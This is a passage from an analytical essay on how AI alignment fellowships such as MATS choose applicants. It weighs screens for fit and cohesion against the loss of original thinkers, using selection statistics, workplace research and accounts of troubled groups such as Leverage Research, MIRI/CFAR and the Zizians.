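Marketing plans are very different from theorems, and the British Psychological Society notes that the benefits appeared over a very short time. A group may give way to a pushy stranger for an hour but stop listening by the second week. According to The Statesman, Hunter and Cushenbery's description of disagreeable people also included confidence and dominance. Creative scientists tend to score high on dominance, so dominance rather than hostility may be what got ideas adopted.

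These experiments count equally against giving applicants credit for being abrasive and against treating abrasiveness as evidence of poor ideas. If abrasiveness is unrelated to originality, a program that rejects abrasive people turns away the same share of original applicants as of all others. How much this harms the program depends on how many people it rejects.

### What the screen costs in originality

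Suppose selectors rate every applicant for fit, and the ratings correlate at −0.2 with originality. This number is an assumption, because nobody has measured the correlation for alignment researchers. A negative correlation could arise if interviewers mark down unfamiliar opinions. Both fit ratings and originality follow a bell curve, as in the earlier selection example.

Applicants in the true top 1% for originality average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so their fit ratings average −0.2 × 2.67, or 0.53 standard deviations below the mean. Individual ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.98. A screen that rejects the lower half of applicants on fit would therefore pass about 29% of this group.

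Now suppose the program only rejects the lowest 5% on fit. The cutoff is 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, which leaves the same applicants 1.11 to spare, and about 87% of them pass. Other assumed correlations give these results:

| Correlation between rated fit and originality | Share of the true top 1% who pass if the lower half is out | Share who pass if the lowest 5% is out |
| --- | --- | --- |
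| −0.3 | 20% | 81% |
| −0.2 | 29% | 87% |
| −0.1 | 39% | 92% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 97% |

The screen removes half of all applicants, so even at zero correlation it removes half of the most original ones. A negative correlation increases the loss, especially at the very top. At −0.2, about 44% of applicants with above-average originality would pass the screen, compared with 29% of the top 1%. Organizers who checked whether their screen was keeping out reasonably original people would see only a mild effect.

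Which row applies depends on what the selectors mean by fit. If they judge only warmth, the weak evidence on agreeableness suggests a correlation with originality near zero. If they judge agreement with the program's views, the correlation could easily be −0.2 or lower. Skill at collaborating might even correlate positively with originality, if people who take criticism well improve their ideas faster. A conduct floor uses evidence of what someone has done rather than a rating, so it may reject fewer than 5% and be less related to originality than the last column assumes.

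The program still has to choose among the applicants who pass the screen. In the earlier example, 1,000 people applied for 50 places, and selecting by a score that correlated at 0.3 with originality admitted 1.9 of the ten most original. If the program first rejects half of the applicants on fit, it has to go further down its list to fill the places, which partly offsets the loss of original applicants. It then admits about 1.5 of the ten if fit and originality are uncorrelated, and 1.0 if their correlation is −0.2. If it rejects only the lowest 5% on fit, it admits 1.9 and 1.7, respectively. These figures assume that the selection score is related to fit only through originality.

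The screen might make up for this loss by making the other fellows more productive or by keeping out someone who would have damaged the group. Suppose one in ten of the most original applicants would make a breakthrough if admitted, and a breakthrough equals the output of 20 ordinary fellows. At a correlation of −0.2, the screen must then raise the whole cohort's output by about 3.7% to offset the loss, while a screen that rejects only the lowest 5% must raise it by about 0.7%. If a breakthrough equals the output of 200 ordinary fellows instead, the required gains are 37% and about 7%.

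## What makes a research group break down?

In the last example, a screen that rejected half of all applicants had to raise the cohort's output by several percent to make up for the original thinkers it turned away. The screen could do this if one harmful member does a lot of damage and it tends to keep such people out. The best-known figures on that damage come from hourly service jobs. A few groups in and around AI alignment have also broken down badly, and their former members disagree about why.

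### What one harmful member can cost

*Toxic Workers* (Housman and Minor, 2015) covers more than 50,000 workers at 11 firms. It classes workers as toxic if an employer fired them for serious misconduct, such as harassment, fraud or violence. Avoiding one toxic worker saved a firm $12,489, according to the trade publication HR Dive, while hiring a star in the top 1% for productivity gained it $5,303. The $12,489 is mostly the cost of replacing colleagues who quit, so lawsuits and low morale would add to it.

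The comparison between the two figures doesn't carry over to research. Even the best cashier can serve only so many customers, which limits how much they are worth. A theorist who changes how others approach a problem might be worth twenty or two hundred ordinary colleagues. But a harmful colleague can also do more damage in research. If one fellow harasses another until the victim leaves the field, the field loses all the work the victim would have done.

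Housman and Minor also define harm much more narrowly than being "hard to work with". According to a Washington Post summary quoted in Working Capital Review's *The Financial Cost of a Toxic Worker*, their study covered the most extreme cases and left out people who are simply annoying or a bad fit. The results therefore support setting a minimum standard of conduct more than screening candidates for cohesion.

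Toxic workers could also look like good applicants. They tended to be highly productive, and before being hired they had said they strongly respected rules. Asking applicants whether they follow the rules may therefore reveal little. Toxic workers were also more overconfident, but creative scientists tend to be unusually self-confident too, so a program that rejects people for overconfidence could lose some of its most original applicants.

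A rough calculation shows when a cohesion screen would be worthwhile. Suppose one applicant in 20 would behave badly enough to reduce every other fellow's output by 10%. An unscreened cohort of 20 would contain one such person on average and lose about 9.5% of its output. If selectors reject the half of applicants they rate lowest on fit, and this removes 80% of the harmful ones, the average cohort will contain 0.4 harmful people and lose 5.7 percentage points less. In the earlier example, where fit correlated at −0.2 with originality, the screen would have to raise output by about 3.7% if a breakthrough equaled 20 ordinary fellows, and by 37% if it equaled 200. The gain from removing harmful people would be enough in the first case but far too small in the second.

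The answer depends heavily on the assumed 80%. If ratings of fit are unrelated to harmful behavior, the screen removes half of the harmful applicants and half of the harmless ones. The average cohort then still contains one harmful person, and the program has given up original applicants without any benefit.

### How the damage spreads

*How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps, Mitchell and Byington, 2006) describes how one person could damage a whole team. This "negative member" persistently withholds effort, expresses negative emotions, or violates important norms about how people treat one another. Teammates start to feel that the situation is unfair, catch the bad mood and lose trust. They then protect themselves, for example by losing their tempers or withdrawing. In a research group, someone whom a colleague regularly mocks might stop showing half-finished arguments to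 anyone, even colleagues who would have helped.

This model is based on a review of earlier research, so the evidence for each step is stronger than the evidence for the whole sequence. Mitchell also argues that people pay more attention to bad behavior than to good. As a result, according to a 2007 University of Washington article, one bad member can spoil a team, and one or two good members can't repair it.

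The definition of a negative member only partly suits research. A fellow who is depressed or exhausted may do little work and express a lot of negative emotion without wronging anyone, and needs help more than exclusion. Selectors might also mistake disagreement for a breach of norms, though Felps and Mitchell distinguish bad apples from people who think differently and challenge the status quo. Vera challenged the status quo when she criticized a mentor's agenda, but she would fit the definition only if she treated her colleagues with contempt week after week.

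Bell's (2007) meta-analysis, *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance*, found that workplace teams performed better when their least agreeable member was more agreeable. It defines harm only as worse team performance. In laboratory studies, personality made almost no difference, perhaps because strangers who work together for an hour don't have time to irritate one another. A residential program lasts long enough for irritation to build up.

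The result gives some support to screening out very disagreeable people, but it doesn't prove that one person caused the poor performance, because a team whose least agreeable member is fairly pleasant usually has pleasant members overall. Group size also matters. If agreeableness follows a bell curve, the least agreeable of five randomly chosen people will average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the least agreeable of twenty about 1.9 below. Nearly every cohort of twenty will therefore include someone quite disagreeable.

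### Helpful scientists and dominant ones

Studies of scientists who died unexpectedly give better evidence about research itself. Such a death is usually unrelated to how well a colleague's work is going, so later changes in that work are probably effects of the loss.

Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, measured how helpful scientists were by how often others thanked them in the acknowledgments of papers. He followed the coauthors of 149 scientists who had died. After a very helpful scientist died, coauthors published as many papers as before, but the quality fell. The death of a productive but unhelpful star had no such effect. Quality fell more when the dead scientist had given criticism and advice than when they had provided materials or technical work.

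Acknowledgments are an imperfect measure of helpfulness, since authors sometimes thank powerful people out of politeness and forget useful conversations. The study also measures missing help rather than active harm. If the unhelpful stars had seriously harmed their coauthors, the coauthors' work should have improved after the stars died, and it didn't. The result is a reason to ask an applicant's former collaborators how the applicant affected their work. Vera's collaborator called her exhausting, but if her objections improved a paper they wrote together, she was helpful in the way that mattered most in Oettl's study.

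A helpful and well-liked scientist can still hold back a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died early. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while people who had never worked with the researcher published more (8.6% more, according to an earlier version of the paper). The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

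Azoulay and his coauthors conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field. They describe intellectual, social and resource barriers to entry, which can exist even if the leader has done nothing wrong. For example, a newcomer may expect the field's reviewers, most of whom trained with the leader, to find a rival approach uninteresting. Screening applicants for a shared outlook would make this problem worse, and screening them for pleasantness wouldn't help.

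These changes took place over years in large fields, so they are weak evidence of what happens in twelve weeks. But alignment theory has few senior researchers and few funders. If one person's agenda dominates a program, the fellows may conclude that everyone who could later employ them expects work on that agenda.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that studied psychology and how people organize themselves, with the aim of greatly improving the world. Many of its members belonged to the same social circles as alignment researchers, though it was not an alignment program. It disbanded its original organization in 2019.

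In *My Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), Zoe Curzi, a former member, described people who worked together, often lived together, and spent long sessions searching one another's minds for psychological problems. They believed their group might be crucial to the future of the world. According to Curzi, rival factions formed, and some members came to believe that other factions were harming them psychologically. She described symptoms of trauma that continued after she left.

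Geoff Anders, who led Leverage, replied publicly that he was deeply sorry and considered Curzi's post basically honest. Cathleen, a former staff member who writes under her first name, gave a more favorable account in *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things* (2021), but also described serious conflict within the group. The accounts don't establish how many members were harmed or how badly, but Anders's reply makes it hard to dismiss Curzi's account as an invention.

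A cohesion screen would probably not have prevented what Curzi described. The practices she objected to were routine in the group, and an applicant who was warm, cooperative and committed to the mission might have joined in more readily than a skeptic. Founders and leaders, who have the most influence over a group's practices, also never go through an entry screen. An outsider, such as a therapist who didn't work or live with the members, would have been better placed to object.

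### MIRI and CFAR

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was an early center of theoretical alignment research. It had close ties to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, compared her experience with Curzi's in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021).

Taylor had a psychotic episode in 2017. She wrote that many researchers worked on secret projects and that MIRI told them not to ask one another about their work. Many people around her expected AI to cause a catastrophe soon and thought very few people could prevent it. She believed that this fear and the secrecy had made it harder for her to discuss her worries and check her own thinking.

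MIRI had explained its secrecy in a 2018 research update. It feared that publishing some results would speed up the development of dangerous AI, and it hoped researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider what was safe to publish. These are serious reasons, but a group that keeps its work secret gives up most outside criticism. Commenters on Taylor's post also gave conflicting accounts of CFAR. An anonymous commenter described heavy psychological pressure there, and Adam Scholl, who had worked at CFAR for years, rejected that description as badly misleading.

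Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who knew many of the people involved, at first blamed much of the trouble on the influence of one man who was not on MIRI's staff. After interviewing more of them, Alexander wrote that he had been wrong to think this man had made people psychotic. Everyone he had talked to had some other risk factor, such as a family history of psychosis or heavy drug use. An interviewer who has known an applicant for an hour is unlikely to predict who will cause such trouble, since even a psychiatrist who had known people involved for years blamed the wrong person.

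It is also hard to tell how much the organizations contributed. Psychotic illness often begins in early adulthood, so a community with hundreds of people in their twenties would see some cases even under ideal conditions. Taylor's account is good evidence of how the secrecy felt to her, but weaker evidence that it made her ill. Either way, she described a problem with the working environment that anyone in her job would have faced.

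### The Zizians

The most extreme case involves a small group whom outsiders call the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, their apparent leader according to the authorities. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Authorities connect the group with six deaths:

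- a member who died during an alleged attack on a California landlord in 2022;
- the landlord, whom someone killed in January 2025;
- a member's parents, shot in their Pennsylvania home at the end of 2022;
- a US Border Patrol agent and another member, who died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025.

In early 2026 seven members were in jail awaiting trial, and several had denied the accusations against them. That June, a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, as Keays (2026) reports in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*. She had earlier written that she didn't kill them.

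Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers argue that agents knew her companion had a valid visa but were still trying to detain them both for "alien smuggling" (Elder-Connors, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). In late September the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and the judge set another hearing for November 23 (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). LaSota will represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland (Fenton, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, 2026).

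The group had limited ties to alignment organizations. LaSota had attended CFAR events, but neither CFAR nor MIRI employed her. In 2019 police arrested her and three others during a protest at a retreat center where CFAR was holding a reunion (Evan Ratliff, *Wired*, 2025). The deaths occurred years later, outside any research program.

An admissions screen can keep a dangerous person out of a program, but it can't stop that person from gathering followers elsewhere. After 2019, a program that checked applicants' past conduct would have had an arrest to investigate, though an arrest doesn't prove guilt. Before then, selectors would have had to rely on unusual beliefs and behavior, which many harmless people in the same community shared. If the charges are true, the group had dangerous members and was isolated from people who might have talked them out of violence. Until the trials establish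 who did what, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

Organizers may still think of this case when they meet a strange applicant. Vera is blunt and unorthodox, as are many mathematicians. The case shows that terrible harm is possible, but it is a poor guide to how likely any one applicant is to cause it.

### Burnout, mentors and shared housing

Most programs are far more likely to have exhausted fellows than violent ones. In 2017 Katia Levecque and colleagues published a survey of 3,659 doctoral students in Flanders, Belgium. About a third were at risk of a common psychiatric disorder, especially depression, a higher share than in comparison groups of other highly educated people. The risk was higher among students with heavy demands, little control over their work, or conflict between work and family. It also varied with their supervisor's leadership style.

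A single survey can't show what caused the distress, and unhappy students may judge their supervisors more harshly. A doctorate also lasts years, and a bad twelve-week fellowship is easier to endure. But fellows have to produce something impressive in that time and often look for their next job before it ends. Theorists may work for weeks with nothing to show for it. If they also believe AI could soon kill everyone, taking a weekend off may seem irresponsible.

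Dependence on one mentor makes all this worse. The same person may set a fellow's project, judge the results and write the reference that decides whether the fellow gets another job. A fellow whose mentor is neglectful or cruel has good reason to keep quiet. Screening applicants for cohesion doesn't help, because the mentor isn't an applicant, and agreeable fellows might be less likely to complain.

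Shared housing makes conflict harder to escape, because leaving the program may mean losing a place to live, a stipend and most of one's friends in the city. Some people will put up with mistreatment rather than lose all of that.

Insularity can harm both a group's research and its members. Outsiders can point out an assumption that everyone in the group shares, and they can tell a fellow when a program is treating them in a way no normal employer would. In a small field, a fellow's mentor, landlord, funder and closest friends may all know one another, leaving nobody independent to ask. People are also slow to believe an accusation against a friend, so a program that selects for social cohesion may have fewer quarrels but take longer to discover serious misconduct.

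### Why past conduct is a better guide than diagnosis or eccentricity

Research on violence gives little support for avoiding applicants who have a psychiatric diagnosis or seem odd, though organizers may be tempted to do so after cases like these. In a 2009 paper, Eric Elbogen and Sally Johnson analyzed data on 34,653 American adults whom researchers had interviewed twice, a few years apart. Past violence predicted violence between the interviews, but severe mental illness alone did not once they accounted for other factors. Richard Van Dorn and colleagues later reanalyzed the same data and found a modest link between mental illness and violence.

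These studies concern violence in the general population, while programs more often deal with bullying, harassment or deception. A diagnosis probably predicts those no better, because it indicates so little about how a person treats others. Two people with bipolar disorder may have nothing else in common. Rejecting people over a diagnosis would also lead fellows to hide their illnesses, and then staff wouldn't learn that someone needed help until after a crisis.

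Eccentricity is also a weak warning sign because it's common and serious harm is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would behave harmfully, the same rate as before. Interviewers find 40% of the harmful applicants odd, and 20% of the harmless ones. Checks turn up well-supported evidence of past harm for 30% of the harmful applicants and, by mistake, for 0.5% of the harmless ones. All these rates are invented, and assuming that harmful people are twice as likely to seem odd is generous to eccentricity as a warning sign.

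| Ground for rejection | Harmful applicants rejected | Harmless applicants rejected | Average number of harmful people left in a cohort of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 1.0 |
| Seems odd in the interview | 20 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 0.76 |
| Well-supported evidence of past harm | 15 of 50 | 5 of 950 | 0.71 |

Rejecting odd applicants removes more harmful people than checking past conduct does, but it also turns away 190 harmless applicants, probably including some of the most original. Losing so many harmless applicants leaves the cohort with slightly more harmful members than if the program had acted only on past conduct. If each harmful member reduces the cohort's output by 9.5%, as before, the check on past conduct prevents a loss of about 2.7%. In the earlier example, even a screen that rejected the lowest 5% on fit needed to raise output by only 0.7% to be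 worthwhile, if a breakthrough equaled the output of 20 ordinary fellows.

Evidence of conduct has limits too. A 22-year-old applicant has a short history, a former employer may be afraid to speak openly, some accusations are false, and people can change. But selectors can ask witnesses and the applicant about a specific claim, such as that the applicant repeatedly threatened a junior colleague, whereas they have no way to check an interviewer's feeling that the applicant is strange.

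Even with the check on past conduct, about half of all cohorts in this example would contain at least one harmful person. Programs therefore also need a safe way for fellows to report mistreatment. Whoever receives the reports needs to be independent of the person being reported and able to remove that person, even if they are a mentor.

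## How do alignment programs choose people?

Nearly everyone who applies to an alignment program would pass a check on past conduct, so the program still has to choose among them. MATS is the easiest program to study because it has published its application steps, how it chooses mentors, and two sets of interviews with employers.

### From application to offer at MATS

For the program that starts in January 2027, MATS selects fellows in three stages. The first is a general application, in which applicants describe their background, write two answers of about 200 to 600 words, name two referees and take a 20-minute test of reasoning about numbers, probability and space. They also choose one or more of seven tracks, including Empirical and Theory.

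The second stage depends on the track. Empirical applicants take one or two standard tests of coding and research taste (judgment about which research is worth doing). Those who pass then apply to streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Theory applicants apply directly to streams, usually by answering short questions but sometimes by writing a research proposal.

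In the third stage, mentors read the applications to their streams, often interview applicants or set them a task, and rank the ones they want. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching process decides the offers from both rankings. MATS also contacts some applicants' referees. It sends them a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

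MATS wants applicants to its Theory track to be independent, fluent in formal reasoning and able to write clearly about abstract ideas. It also wants people who will keep working on problems where finding the right formalization is part of the work. One stream, about when people can justifiably trust AI systems, treats an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. If both skills ran from 0 to 10, someone with 5 in each would score 25, while someone with 9 in one and 1 in the other would score 9. Another stream has no required qualifications and asks for "very clear and curious thinking".

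Neel Nanda, a mentor who studies what happens inside AI models, watches candidates do research before he chooses fellows. MATS (2025) announced that about 32 people would join his five-week online program for Summer 2026 and about 8 of them would continue to the 12-week in-person program. The online program resembles the long contact that most of yams and colleagues' interviewees favored for spotting Connectors. Few mentors could spend five weeks on about 24 people who won't continue.

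### How many get in

Ryan Kidd, a co-executive director of MATS, has said that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, its first program with open applications, and 4.3% in Summer 2025. It accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application in 2025.

Later figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned working analysis from May 2026 that sits outside MATS's own website. It covers Summer 2026:

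| Stage | All applicants | Applicants who chose Theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 687 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 600 |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 229 |
| Won a place on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 36 |

About 5.7% of all applicants received offers, compared with 5.2% of those who chose Theory. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 36 who chose Theory and received offers may have gone to empirical streams.

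A low acceptance rate shows that many people want to get into MATS, but not that MATS picks the right ones. Suppose again that a selection score correlates at 0.3 with originality. A program that admits 33% of applicants would take about 65% of the most original 1% of them, and a program that admits 4.3% would take about 17%. Because so many more people apply now, MATS may still admit a greater number of highly original people than it did in 2022, but it probably turns away a larger share of them.

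In Summer 2026 most rejections came before any mentor had read the application. A language model graded applicants' materials against a rubric, and about 60% of those who had passed the first screen went no further. For the Empirical track, the score was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The process also multiplied an applicant's research skills score by 1 if their experience matched the streams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant from a distant field who deserved 4 out of 5 for research skills would get 2.4, which would lower her total by 0.8. Perfect soft skills couldn't make up the difference, since raising them from 0 to 5 added only 0.75. The formula therefore penalized unfamiliar backgrounds much more than weak soft skills, although MATS says it welcomes talented people whom traditional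 pipelines overlook.

Once an application reaches the mentors, an unusual applicant has a better chance, because she needs to impress the mentors of only one stream. If Vera applied to ten streams and had an independent 10% chance of being selected for each, her chance of being selected for at least one would be about 65%, whereas a committee that averaged the mentors' opinions would almost certainly reject her. But only a third of the people who chose Theory in Summer 2026 reached the mentors. If Vera had the same odds of getting that far, her overall chance would be about 22%.

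Mentors want different things. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant whom twelve mentors interviewed and five accepted, which was unusually many. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compared the applicants chosen by different groups of empirical streams in Summer 2026. Streams that study the inside of AI models strongly favored mathematical skill. Streams working on how to control and oversee AI favored soft skills, while those testing for dangerous capabilities tended to choose people with lower soft-skills scores. The last result may be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that mentors don't share a single standard of cohesion.

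### Do the scores predict how fellows do?

MATS mentors rate their fellows on skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission. MATS can use these ratings to check whether its tests predict success in the program, but not whether it selects original people, because mentors don't rate originality.

For several years, MATS applicants took CodeSignal, a commercial programming test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but that the scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three successive cohorts). It recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but range restriction makes the evidence weaker than it looks. MATS had selected partly on these scores, and people it admitted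 despite a poor score probably had other strengths that mentors valued.

Combining several kinds of information predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined test scores, education and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores in one model per cohort. The models explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. With only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort and several predictors, chance could account for about a tenth of the variation, so the true figures are probably lower.

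In the newer test of research taste, applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction. In Summer 2026, streams ranked 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. The test scores were almost uncorrelated with the general score for empirical applicants (0.03), so the test seems to measure something the general score doesn't. But mentors may have looked at the test results before choosing applicants, and nobody yet knows whether people who do well on the test produce better research. The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI tools scored as highly on average as the top group, which suggests that AI misuse could undermine any program's written test of judgment.

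### Who chooses the mentors?

At MATS, mentors choose the fellows, so whoever chooses the mentors largely decides which kinds of research the program supports. MATS accepted every mentor applicant for Summer 2022 and 27% of applicants for Winter 2026, according to Kidd. He told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that 275 people had applied to mentor in a summer program, probably Summer 2026, and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them.

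Filan's *MATS Mentor Selection* describes a "chain of trust", in which advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows and fellows often choose their projects. MATS staff oversee each step but don't have to be experts in every kind of research. For Winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, and MATS had about 80 places. Twelve advisors from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the prospective mentors. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied.

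The middle group is important for new theory. If two advisors give a prospective mentor 9 and two give her 3, her average is 6, and she gets in only if the staff think her work adds variety. Kidd told Haimes that MATS still uses the middle group this way. For the summer program, MATS accepted roughly the top 10% outright and rejected the bottom 40%. It then chose among the rest using past ratings of returning mentors and a list of promising but neglected agendas. Kidd compared these choices to a portfolio of moonshots, each unlikely to succeed but together a sizable part of the program.

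Kidd also said that in MATS's early days he tried to reproduce how its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, made decisions, and recruited the kind of experts the funder would consult. Haimes worried that MATS was choosing mentors to suit its funder. Kidd denied this and said that MATS no longer consults Coefficient Giving about individual choices. Even so, if the same circle of experts advises the funder and rates the mentors, researchers whose agenda they dislike could have trouble getting either money or fellows.

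Commenters on Filan's account objected that outsiders couldn't judge the first step of the selection process because MATS had kept the advisors' names secret. MATS replied that advisors gave more honest ratings when they were anonymous, and it later published some of the names.

### What other programs look for

AI Safety Camp chooses people in two stages. People who want to lead a project need an idea and some research experience, and the camp helps them turn the idea into a plan. Each lead then reviews applications and picks a team. Vera could apply as a lead with her definition of a machine's goal, and only the people who chose to join her would have to like her.

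Two other programs, the Anthropic Fellows Program and LASR Labs, rely more on people who can carry out a given project. Over 40% of the first cohort of Anthropic Fellows later joined Anthropic full time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the announcement. The fellowship thus also works as a long job trial, so its mentors have reason to ask whether they would want an applicant as a colleague. LASR Labs is a 13-week program in London where people work in teams of three or four, each of which writes one paper. It has no strict requirements but expects successful applicants to have experience in research, in industry or with language models, or to have done some of a relevant doctorate.

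Programs also differ in how much admission depends on whether a particular mentor likes the applicant. Pivotal gives shortlisted applicants a video interview, a task from the mentor they hope to work with and a personal interview. At ERA, a research manager matches fellows with mentors after admission. Fellows have less say in who mentors them, but applicants don't have to win over a particular mentor to get in. Pivotal also pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it later accepts, which may bring in people who know past fellows.

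The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering in the future, lets summer fellows work on their own projects. Its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* describes a team who share "a profound drive to make the biggest difference they can". Someone can share that drive and still think everyone else's research is mistaken, so this kind of agreement on a mission needn't exclude original people.

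The table sorts these criteria by what they probably favor. The last column is a judgment, since most programs don't say how much weight they give each criterion.

| Program | Criterion or step | What it probably favors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, Theory track | Independence and willingness to find the right formalization | Originality |
| MATS, Empirical track | Tests of coding and research taste | Execution, with some weight on judgment |
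| MATS, all tracks | Motivation to contribute to AI safety, references | Mission agreement and trust within the field |
| AI Safety Camp, project leads | An idea of their own and some research experience | Originality |
| AI Safety Camp, team members | The project lead's choice | Execution or cohesion, depending on the lead |
| Anthropic Fellows | Work on ideas that mentors present | Execution |
| LASR Labs | Experience in research or industry | Execution |
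| Pivotal | Mentor's task, then a personal interview | Execution, then possibly cohesion |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Own project, shared drive to do good | Originality and mission agreement |
| PIBBSS fellowship | Training in another field, no project required | Originality |
| PIBBSS residency | Doctoral level or beyond, in most cases | Research experience |

None of these programs openly screens for likability. Where they favor cohesion, they do so mostly through mission agreement, references and interviews, all of which can also help them judge an applicant's work.

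### What employers told MATS

Programs have a strong reason to choose people employers will hire. In early 2024, yams and colleagues found that few organizations were interested in hiring Connectors, though most would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. Small organizations typically form around one Connector's vision and then need Iterators to pursue it. One interviewee complained that many "idea guys" don't have very good ideas. yams and colleagues concluded that MATS should favor Iterators, avoid selecting against Amplifiers, and treat the program as a residency for Connectors, without putting too much weight on their short-term output.

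Demand from existing employers is a poor measure of how much the field needs new agendas. One commenter compared asking organizations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company needs only one, but an economy would be in trouble if nobody started new companies.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organizations still mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the everyday work of running experiments. The forecast comes from a small group, and MATS presents the study as a synthesis of impressions. If the forecast is right, a program that selects only for what employers want today will train people for work that AI will increasingly do.

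In the second study, organizations relied most on having worked directly with a candidate, or on an endorsement from someone whose judgment they already trusted. They gave these more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. Senior researchers have little time to supervise anyone, so a bad hire does a lot of damage. Ordinary academic references are not much help because, as one interviewee said, every professor calls their students brilliant.

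Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell whether fellows could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Either length would give employers more evidence about how someone works than about whether a new theory will succeed.

### How references become a cohesion screen

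A reference from someone the selectors trust can reveal that an applicant improves other people's work, or that he bullies colleagues. Requiring such references can also unintentionally keep original people out. An applicant first has to work with such a person, which is easier for people who live near an office full of alignment researchers or have already been through a program. That person then has to think well of the applicant's judgment, and people tend to think well of judgments they share. If Vera's notes imply that most senior researchers are working on the wrong problem, few senior researchers will vouch for her research taste.

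Figures from Summer 2026 fit this account. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of the others. Applicants with such a referee were 11% of all applicants but 26% of those ranked. The difference could simply mean that they have more relevant experience.

In the Winter 2026 cohort, mentors later gave fellows with a referee at a safety organization an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the rest. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not help predict these ratings once reviewers' scores were known. The comparison could easily miss a real benefit because it covered only 86 fellows, all of whom had passed selection. It also considered only where referees worked, and what they wrote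 may be much more informative.

The effect can build up over a career. About three-quarters of fellows continue into MATS's extension of 6 to 12 months, which requires a mentor's endorsement. The mentor may later recommend the fellow to an employer, and the fellow may become a mentor and choose others. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports a survey of 123 alumni, who credited MATS mainly with connections and a stronger résumé, and less with building their skills directly. The survey was voluntary, but the result suggests that someone who misses a first endorsement could lose much more than twelve weeks of research.

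MATS also measured agreement with its outlook more directly. In Summer 2026, applicants ranked a list of AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. A low score is useful when it means that an applicant has never thought about the risks, as it may, but an applicant who has thought hard about them and disagrees with the reference order would also score low. A short written explanation of the ranking would help selectors tell the two apart.

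### A recruiting workshop at MIRI

Workshops let recruiters talk with applicants for days, but they make it hard for applicants to know when someone is judging them. MIRI used the workshop series AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) partly to find people to hire. CFAR staff had started the series, which introduced computer scientists to concerns about AI. Many participants came for reasons other than getting a job.

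One applicant, Arthur, came to the workshop hoping that MIRI would recruit him. In *AIRCS Workshop*, he describes a recruiter chatting with MIRI staff and other participants on the last night about how much they enjoyed recruiting, because it led them to extremely interesting people, who were hard to find. Arthur still didn't know whether MIRI wanted him and found the conversation extremely awkward. One of the organizers later replied that they had needed to talk to colleagues before deciding.

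This is one rejected applicant's account, and the organizer's reason for waiting is sensible. Nothing in it suggests that MIRI rejected Arthur for his social manner. But when recruiters and applicants spend their evenings together, someone who is relaxed has more chances to seem interesting, as with Rivera's airplane test. A shy theorist might spend the evening worrying about what to say. Selectors in Nanda's five-week trial also observe applicants for a long time, but they watch them do research, and applicants know from the start when the decision will come.

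### Have MATS fellows got better?

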